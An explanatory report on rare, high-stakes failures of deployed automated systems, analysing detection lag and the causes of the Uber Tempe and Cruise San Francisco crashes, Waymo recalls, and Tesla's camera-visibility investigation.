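# Rare, high-stakes failures of deployed AI systems that are noticed only after harm: from self-driving car crashes to financial decisions

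## What is a discrete, high-stakes failure, and why is it noticed late?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash was obvious at once, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took twenty months to adopt its report on the cause, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

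An AI system can work well almost every time and then fail in a single event that injures someone or loses a lot of money. The best-documented examples involve self-driving cars. Automated trading, pricing, lending and benefit systems fail too, though many of them use ordinary software or fixed rules rather than machine learning. Some of the terms needed to compare these failures have more than one meaning in the literature.

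### The terms

A *discrete failure* is a single identifiable event, such as a crash or a runaway burst of orders on a stock exchange. A *diffuse failure* is spread over many decisions, each too small or too ordinary to stand out. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) draw much the same contrast between fatal crashes, which are "catastrophic and visible", and subtler failures such as new forms of addiction to personalised content.

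The public record of AI harm is biased towards discrete failures, so their number in it does not show that they outnumber diffuse ones. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. Hoffmann points out that many harms never occur as separate incidents, so a collection of incidents cannot easily record them, and that the database depends on journalists, who favour events that grab attention.

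Computer engineering's definition of a catastrophic failure works well for *high stakes*. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or so different in kind that the two can't be compared. For example, a taxi ride may be worth twenty dollars to the passenger, but a death on the way is not on the same scale. One loan at a slightly wrong rate is a minor failure by this standard. However, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper (Perset and Aranda, 2024), allows for small incidents to accumulate into a serious one, so a diffuse failure can be high-stakes even if no single decision in it is.

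A *near miss* is an event in which the system acted dangerously but harmed nobody. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and use "incident" only for events that caused actual harm.

In this report, a *silent failure* is a wrong output or action that triggers no error message or alarm. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignalled failure and use "silent failure" for a system that stops producing any output, which people tend to notice.

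*Ground truth* is the fact that shows whether a decision was right, such as whether a borrower repaid. Lenders learn this only about the people they lent to. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* when outcomes are known only for the cases a system approved, which hides its wrong refusals.

Finally, *detection lag* is the time between the first wrong action and the moment when someone able to respond recognises it as a failure. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites MiDAS, an automated system in Michigan that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. (Software can fail in this way without machine learning.) One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him two years later. A falsely accused person knows of the mistake as soon as he hears of the charge, but he cannot correct the system,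 so the lag continues until an official who can correct it accepts that it is wrong.

### Three cases

A fatal crash is clearly discrete and high-stakes, the ground truth is visible at the scene, and the detection lag is short. It may still be a silent failure in the strict sense if the car's software raised no alarm before the impact.

For a second, hypothetical case, suppose that for a month a lender's pricing software sets rates 0.2 percentage points too high on 5,000 loans of $20,000 each. Each borrower overpays by about $40 a year, and together they overpay by about $200,000 a year. The failure is diffuse and silent. Repayment does not reveal the error, because a borrower who repays in full at the wrong rate looks like a success. Someone has to work out what the rate should have been. This can be done in a morning if the software only looked up rates in a mistyped table. If a machine-learned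 model set the price, there may be no agreed right answer to compare with. The textbook chapter *Safety* makes the general point that such models lack meaningful specifications, so even the meaning of "correct" can be unclear. The mistyped table also shows that a diffuse failure can have a discrete origin, in this case one wrong entry on one day, because "diffuse" describes how the failure appears and not what caused it.

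The third case is a real one, from Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, described the event in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). This was a discrete failure, and it was a near miss because the car hit nobody.

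Whether the failure was high-stakes depends on whether it is judged by what happened or by what could plausibly have happened. It caused no harm, but its plausible consequences put it in the same category as the crashes. NHTSA took roughly that view when it wrote to Waymo that such behaviour may raise the risk of crashes and injuries. Waymo replied in a later filing with the regulator that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working throughout. That makes a child's death less likely but doesn't change how severe that outcome would be. It seems better to judge the stakes of rare failures by the plausible outcome, since the actual outcome is partly luck.

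### How an automated driving system works

An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, with or without a human supervisor on board. It works in a cycle that repeats many times a second.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. The Tempe car combined radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to detect objects and work out their paths (KPBS, 2019). The software then classifies each object, for example as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a bus or a parked car, and uses the class to help predict what the object will do next. A parked car will probably stay where it is, but a pedestrian at the kerb may not. Planning software chooses a path and speed to suit the predictions, and control software turns the plan into braking, steering and acceleration. Machine-learned models usually do much of the classifying and predicting.

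When one component makes a mistake early in the cycle, the next component receives the wrong output as its input. Avižienis and colleagues call this error propagation. The school-bus fault, which did not involve the sensors, was of this type. According to Waymo, a new method of predicting what other road users intended led the software to wrongly compute that the car was in the bus's way. An older feature, meant to keep Waymo's cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, then moved the car forward.

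Every such system has an *operating domain*, which engineers and regulators call the "operational design domain", consisting of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Within that domain, a Level 4 system on the industry's scale of automation does all the driving and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something breaks, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Level 2 driver assistance also steers and controls speed, but NHTSA requires the driver to stay fully engaged, and it is not an automated driving system in the sense used here.

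Under NHTSA's order on crash reporting, a system that can do the whole driving task counts as an automated driving system even when a safety operator sits behind the wheel. The Tempe car was a *supervised* car, whose operator was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed. A *driverless* car has no such operator, though a remote worker may send it information or advice without driving it. Removing the operator removes the last chance for a human to brake in time. It also removes a witness, so anyone investigating what the car did must rely on its recordings, any passengers, and people in the street.

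### From latent fault to attribution

The path from a fault to its explanation has six steps: latent fault, triggering situation, wrong action, harm, recognition, and attribution to the system. Each step takes time for a different reason. The dates for Waymo's school-bus fault are unusually exact because the company had to give a chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In a *recall*, a vehicle's maker formally notifies a regulator of a safety defect and explains how it will repair the defect, often with a software update.

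**Latent fault.** A fault can sit in a system without doing anything until some input activates it. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. Waymo's fault arrived with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The feature that keeps cars out of the way of buses was older and had not caused this behaviour before. Tests of each part alone might well have found nothing. *Safety* lists unanticipated interactions between components that each work as specified as a common source of accidents. This is the best time to find a fault, because no car has yet done anything wrong and detection lag has not begun.

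**Triggering situation.** How long a fault stays dormant depends on how often the circumstances that trigger it come up. That depends in turn on *exposure*, the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles driven or loans decided. Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, according to NHTSA. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault came on 22 September, 33 days after the release date and about a week after wide deployment. At the same rate per mile, a fleet a hundredth of the size would take a hundred times as long, on average, to have such an event. Triggers can also be hard to repeat. Avižienis and colleagues call most of the faults left in large, complex software "elusive" because they need a rare combination of internal state and outside demands, and engineers may fail to reproduce them.

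The detection lag starts when the system takes the **wrong action**, often without setting off an alarm. A *runtime monitor* is a check that runs beside a deployed system and raises an alarm or forces a safe response when it detects a problem. It can raise false alarms or miss real faults. The school-bus fault would have been hard for many monitors to detect. All the sensors worked, and the software's own logic called for the car to move off, so a monitor that compared the car's movements with its plan would have found no discrepancy. A *kill switch* stops an automated system at once, either by hand or when the system crosses a limit. It also works only if someone sees a reason to press it or has set the limit in the right place.

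**Harm.** A wrong action can cause harm within a second in traffic, or after years of instalments in lending. It may also never cause harm. *Safety* defines a hazard as a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for an accident. This largely explains why people notice failures late. Without a good monitor, harm is the clearest sign that a system has failed, and the system keeps repeating the wrong action as long as luck prevents harm. Waymo linked twelve traffic citations, from 25 September to 14 November, to the same fault. All 3,067 cars in the recall had run the affected software. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one fault produces the same error in many copies of a system. Each day of delay in noticing such a failure therefore carries more risk in a large fleet than in a small one.

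**Recognition.** Some events are recognised at once. When a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the regulator the same day (NHTSA, 2026). The Atlanta event took longer. NHTSA learned of it from a media report and opened its evaluation on 17 October, 25 days afterwards. Separately, Waymo's field monitoring picked up an event of 22 September, and in October its engineers identified the behaviour while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. One fault can therefore have several detection lags, depending on whose recognition counts. The engineers found this fault by counting, as one would look for a diffuse failure, even though each pass was a discrete event that anyone on the pavement could have described.

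**Attribution.** An event can be obvious at once while its cause stays unknown for months, as in Tempe. Hoffmann counts something as AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour, which can be hard to establish. *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast and fails to recognise pedestrians. The cause could be a wrong judgement of the proper speed, a weak pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller, a brake fault, or several of these together.

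Human involvement makes it even harder to identify what failed. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and its software prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. The failure could lie with the driving system, the worker, or the arrangement that made a child's safety depend on a one-word answer from another state. Waymo traced the fault in its software within weeks, but that is the manufacturer's own account. An independent finding takes longer, and the NTSB was still working on the cause in March 2026.

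People notice a crash immediately, but finding its cause can take more than a year. The mispriced loans may go unnoticed for years, but once someone notices, the cause is probably quick to find in the rate table.

### Harm without warning, and warnings without action

A long detection lag can occur even when nobody was careless. Avižienis and colleagues describe systems that do exactly what their specification requires and still fail, because the specification was wrong. People may recognise such a failure only by its consequences, because there was no earlier signal to notice.

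In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's managers could review how their operators behaved at the wheel but, as Raji and Dobbe recount from the NTSB's findings, rarely did. Recordings do not end a detection lag if nobody watches them. These were test cars on public roads, so their makers should have expected them to make mistakes, and the NTSB emphasized the missing safeguards more than the technical error. Harm that comes without warning is a reason to search harder for problems, with better tests or new monitors. But if there were warnings and nobody read them, collecting more data may only add to what goes unread. The company instead needs someone with the duty to review the data and the authority to stop the cars.

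Hindsight blurs the line, since almost any earlier oddity can look like a warning after a crash. A fairer test is whether the signal would have stood out at the time from everything else the same people were receiving. The school-bus case is somewhere in between. Waymo describes an interaction that nobody had foreseen. But NHTSA thought it very likely, given the number of miles the fleet had driven, that similar incidents had happened before the one in the news. Waymo's chronology, however, dates the first known event from this fault to the same day as that incident. If NHTSA was right, either the earlier incidents had another cause or nobody followed up on any trace they left.

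## What went wrong inside the car in the two best-documented crashes?

Public records show almost second by second what the software was computing in two crashes. One is the Tempe crash, and the other happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Each car detected the woman it hit well before the collision, and neither was reporting a fault at the time. The records show separately what the sensors registered, what the software inferred, what the car did, and what an attentive person could have seen.

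### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

Uber's test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route that the company's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The automated driving system was in control, with one operator in the driver's seat. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, as the woman crossed from its left to its right with her bicycle at a point with no crosswalk.

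The car's radar detected her in time, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked an object there until the crash. The problem was how the software predicted her path. It classified objects as vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians or "other", and usually assigned each object a goal based on its class. For instance, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from that goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already located it.

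According to the NTSB, the software discarded this history whenever an object changed class, and treated the object as new. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still work out from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never did so even once. Investigators reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

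| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
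| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its way |

Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a classification lasted long enough for a little history to build up, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software assumed her goal was to travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's own lane. The software again predicted that she was a stationary object and planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds it predicted a collision, but apparently for the wrong reason, since it predicted that she would move like a bicycle travelling in the car's lane.

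### One second without braking

The car could no longer steer round the pedestrian, and Uber's system classed the situation as an emergency because avoiding the collision would have taken a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a sharper onset of braking than Uber allowed. The system was designed to hold back its brakes for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but nothing told her that it had begun. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking.

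When the one-second period ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph, down from 44.8 mph mostly because it was slowing for a right turn that the software had already planned at the next junction.

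The collision was unavoidable 1.2 seconds before impact only within the limits Uber had set. Police tests found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that stretch of road. At that rate, it would have needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph, and the recorded speeds imply that it had about 73 feet left. A braking delay of 0.1 seconds would have used up the difference, so the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian. But even with a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph. This rough calculation ignores the extra time she would have had to walk clear.

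Volvo had also fitted the car with simpler safeguards, a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both shut down whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

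### Why the car reported nothing, and what the operator could have seen

Uber's system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, and nothing it defined as a fault had occurred. It treated events such as a sensor error or a data-recording problem as faults, and responded by disengaging with an audible alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. But a change in how the software classified an object was part of normal operation. The software had no ground truth to check its classifications against, and nothing in the design that the NTSB describes treated a rapid series of changes as a sign of trouble. The failure produced no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

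The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

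The crash was easier to avoid than footage from the car's forward camera suggests. The woman appears in the footage only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who stood at the site at the same hour could see much further. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away, though he knew someone would be there. The NTSB was more cautious. It assumed that a driver coming out of the bend might not have noticed the woman until 3.9 seconds before impact, and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond.

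The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors, which it traced to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails. Naming the operator's failure as the main cause seems a little odd, because the NTSB's own review of the research found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which was the job Uber had given this operator.

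Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to take notes on the system's behaviour. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers checking in-car video caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the video of the operator in the crash.

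Uber's training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Yet the software's design did not account for jaywalkers, so it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk.

The NTSB also blamed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had removed the one-second suppression, made the system keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, left Volvo's safeguards on and put a second person back in the car.

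### San Francisco: the wrong response after the impact

Much of the evidence on the second crash comes from the company involved. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, with large parts of Exponent's analysis blacked out. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is the most useful outside analysis. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines and was much more critical of the car, though he had only the data Cruise had published.

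At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car had already been tracking her for half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted that she would clear its lane in time, and it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed in front of it. She did clear it, but then stopped in the Nissan's lane.

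The software now predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision. It checked both against the Cruise car's own planned path and found no conflict, but according to Exponent, it did not check whether the two might hit each other. The Nissan, whose driver fled afterwards, struck her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and carried her on its bonnet and roof before throwing her into the next lane. By then the Cruise software was tracking her only on and off. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before impact, because the software detected something occupying the road ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

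Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car should have avoided this first contact. Exponent calculates that the car could have stopped in time if it had issued a brake command at least 0.78 seconds before impact, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman concludes from the stopping calculation that the car had enough time. But she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so the car would have had to react instantly.

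Koopman is more convincing about the seconds before that. A pedestrian had just been hit a few feet from the car, in full view of its cameras, and the car then sped up slightly. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have braked on seeing the Nissan hit her, and that braking any earlier than the car did might have made the impact less severe, but it did not work out by how much. Koopman adds that the car may have broken California's traffic rules even earlier, by accelerating towards someone in a crosswalk.

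What happened next is much less disputed. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, which part of the car had made contact, and how severe the impact seemed. A frontal collision should have triggered an emergency stop here. The front bumper had struck the woman, but the software was tracking her position inaccurately and registered a side impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, says this error could happen when a pedestrian is low on the ground in the car's path. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic.

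Even that response should have kept the car where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. However, the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a proper stopping place. A correct map might have kept the car still despite the mistake about the impact.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. It moved off again a twentieth of a second later, with her underneath, and reached 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The manoeuvre ended because her body resisted the car's motion, causing a mismatch in wheel speeds that the system registered as degraded driving ability. Without that mismatch, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet, according to Koopman's reading of the Quinn Emanuel report.

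A driver might not have seen her legs from the front seat, but Exponent says an alert driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

It is still unclear exactly where the woman was when the Cruise car hit her. According to Exponent, she was lying face down in the road. Koopman believes she was at least partly on the car's bonnet, because a remote worker who watched the video feed described seeing her "flung onto hood". If the worker was right, the fault may be broader than the recall filing suggests, and not limited to people low on the ground.

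### Who learned of the dragging, and when

People recognised the crash at once but learned of the dragging more slowly, even within Cruise. Remote workers in Arizona, employed by a contractor, connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still moving. One later recalled that it was "already pulling over to the side". A contractor at the scene photographed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind where the car finally stopped. Cruise's incident team nevertheless first labelled the event a minor collision, and raised it to the highest level only at 11:31 p.m.

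By then senior managers were focusing on news reports that blamed their car and did not mention the Nissan. A full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify staff until it had processed all the car's data, more than four hours later. At 3:45 a.m. a director who had looked at the data from the remote centre posted that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence, apart from the photographs and videos taken at the scene, that any Cruise employee had understood this on the night of the crash. Koopman points out that such statements about employees can be misleading, because the remote workers were contractors.

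More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The two accounts together give this record of what Cruise disclosed:

| Date (2023) | Recipient | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Journalists | Nothing; the video stopped before or at the car's impact with the woman |
| 3 October | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nobody mentioned it; Cruise says it played or tried to play the full video, the DMV says it did not see the dragging |
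| 3 October | NHTSA | Nobody mentioned it in the meeting; Cruise sent the full video within hours but left the dragging out of its written report |
| 3 October | City police, fire and transport officials | Full video, with discussion |
| 11 October | NHTSA | Left out of a second written report |
| 13 to 16 October | DMV | Full video |
| 2 November | NHTSA | Described in a third report and in the recall filing |

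Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody told them what it showed. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that anyone had intended to deceive them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview the regulators, and could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen.

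Meanwhile the rest of the fleet kept driving with the same software. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare event. Cruise later estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later the company paused its driverless cars everywhere. Cruise recalled 950 copies of the system and issued a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

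Vogt resigned. The company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In January 2024, Cruise said it was cooperating with inquiries by the DMV, the California Public Utilities Commission, NHTSA, the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Koopman argues that the lack of openness did more than the crash to shut down Cruise's operations. This is plausible, but the failure to disclose was only part of the DMV's stated reasons for the suspension.

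### How the two failures differ

In Tempe, the software misjudged the hazard from first detection to impact. Until the last 1.2 seconds, it did not predict that anyone would cross the car's path, so driving on was a reasonable response to what it had inferred. In San Francisco, the software tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute and lost track of her only after the Nissan had hit her. The clearest error came after the car had stopped, when it moved off again because of a mistaken diagnosis.

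Both cars lost information they had already collected. Uber's software discarded an object's track each time it reclassified the object, while Cruise's lost track of a person it had followed for over half a minute and then relied on a poor estimate of her position. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. Koopman uses the engineering term *functional insufficiency* for a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation it meets, and the term fits the Uber crash in Tempe equally well.

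The rules that caused the harm had sensible purposes. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent needless emergency stops, and Cruise's pull-over was meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been especially keen to clear the road because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets.

The main practical difference between the crashes was how much time there was to act. Once the Cruise car had stopped, it could have waited for a remote worker, and one was connected within seconds. A rule to stay still until a person had looked would have prevented the dragging without any improvement in the car's perception. Waiting could have blocked a lane or led another vehicle to hit the stopped car, but these risks were small compared with the harm from the dragging. Uber's car had no similarly safe default at 45 mph, because braking hard for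 every object it couldn't classify would endanger the traffic behind it. It needed either better predictions or a backup, and Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and taken the second person out of the car.

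## What kinds of failure recur across self-driving fleets?

Companies and regulators have described many more failures since the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, most of them less severe. Five kinds matter most here: a wrong response to a hazard the car has recognised, sensors that degrade without a timely warning, one error repeated in many cars, a human supervisor who does not step in, and a change in the surroundings that affects a whole fleet at once. A single event can belong to several of these kinds.

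The evidence is uneven. A recall report is the manufacturer's own account, and some manufacturers leave the cause blank. NHTSA's investigators begin with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, but the defect is only alleged at both stages.

### The car recognises the hazard and responds wrongly

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away without injuring anyone.

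Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, describing a general defect in which its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect floodwater on faster roads. The error therefore occurs after detection, somewhere between recognising the water and choosing how to respond. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the reason is unknown. The software may have underestimated the depth or given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, and these problems would need different repairs. Slowing down is often a sensible response to doubt, because it gives the car more time and makes a collision less severe. Deep water is an exception, since a car that enters it slowly can still lose control.

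Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy does not change what a car will do if it meets a flood that the restrictions do not cover. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

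Waymo has reported related errors. In the school-bus case, the car yielded correctly before moving off again. In July 2026, Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo could have found the flood problem by searching its records for every time a car detected possibly impassable water and kept moving. Most such crossings would probably have ended well because the water turned out to be shallow, and would have looked like successful trips, but some would have been near misses. Waymo's chronology begins with the car in San Antonio and includes no earlier crossing.

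### The cameras degrade and the warning comes late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Level 2 driver assistance, despite its name. It relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can impair their view. When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, it added software (a runtime monitor) to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works well enough.

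NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility began in October 2024 with four crashes. By 18 March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, investigators had identified nine, in which one person died and another was injured. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reported that NHTSA was examining whether six more crashes were related. The upgraded inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from 2.4 million.

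In July 2026, NHTSA still called the defect "alleged" in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The late warnings are fairly well documented, but it is harder to show that earlier ones would have prevented the crashes. Tesla's own analysis was that an update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla began work on that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the report prompted the work.

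A late warning is especially dangerous in a Level 2 car because the driver is the only backup. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asked Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether Tesla's public claims were accurate, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Another request concerned an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. The title alone is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond.

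Crashes are a poor measure of how late a warning comes, because warnings can also come late on trips that end safely. NHTSA asked Tesla how long its system took to recognise an obscuring condition once it came into view, and how long it then took to issue an alert. Tesla could measure both intervals on ordinary trips, using human reviewers or a second type of sensor to determine when the view deteriorated. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

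### The same error appears in many copies

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was towing a pickup backwards along a road's shared centre turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, the relative speeds were low, and nobody was hurt.

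Waymo said in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The formal filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adds that the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it never fell into line behind the truck. A moving car usually goes roughly where it points, and a towed one usually follows the vehicle pulling it, but this pickup did neither. The explanation is plausible and specific, but it comes from Waymo. The company discussed the crashes with NHTSA five times before it filed the recall.

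Two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup. Waymo, which had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by then, called such an encounter "exceptionally rare". However, that rarity is little evidence of how likely a second crash was after the first. Suppose a human driver has a 1% chance of hitting the pickup. If two drivers judge it independently, both will hit it in about one in 10,000 such encounters. Two cars with the same software may fail in the same circumstances, so if each has a 1% chance, both could hit it in almost one in 100. Common-cause failures are dangerous because they make repeated crashes like this more likely. Since both Phoenix crashes involved the same truck, they are weak evidence of how often cars meet such a tow, but much stronger evidence that the software would fail again in the same situation.

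All 444 cars in the recall had the faulty software. Waymo began updating them nine days after the crashes and finished on 12 January 2024, about a month before it filed the recall.

This type of fault can be unusually easy to check for before a crash. The software predicts where a vehicle will go, and the car's sensors show where it went within seconds, so comparing the two takes little extra work. Engineers could search a fleet's recordings for vehicles that persistently strayed from their predicted paths. In this case, the search would have worked only if a Waymo car had already passed a similar tow without hitting it. Once the first car had hit the pickup, there was no time to repair the software, but several minutes might have been enough to send other cars away from the truck. Someone at Waymo would have had to realise that the car had made contact and know that nearby cars could hit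 the same vehicle.

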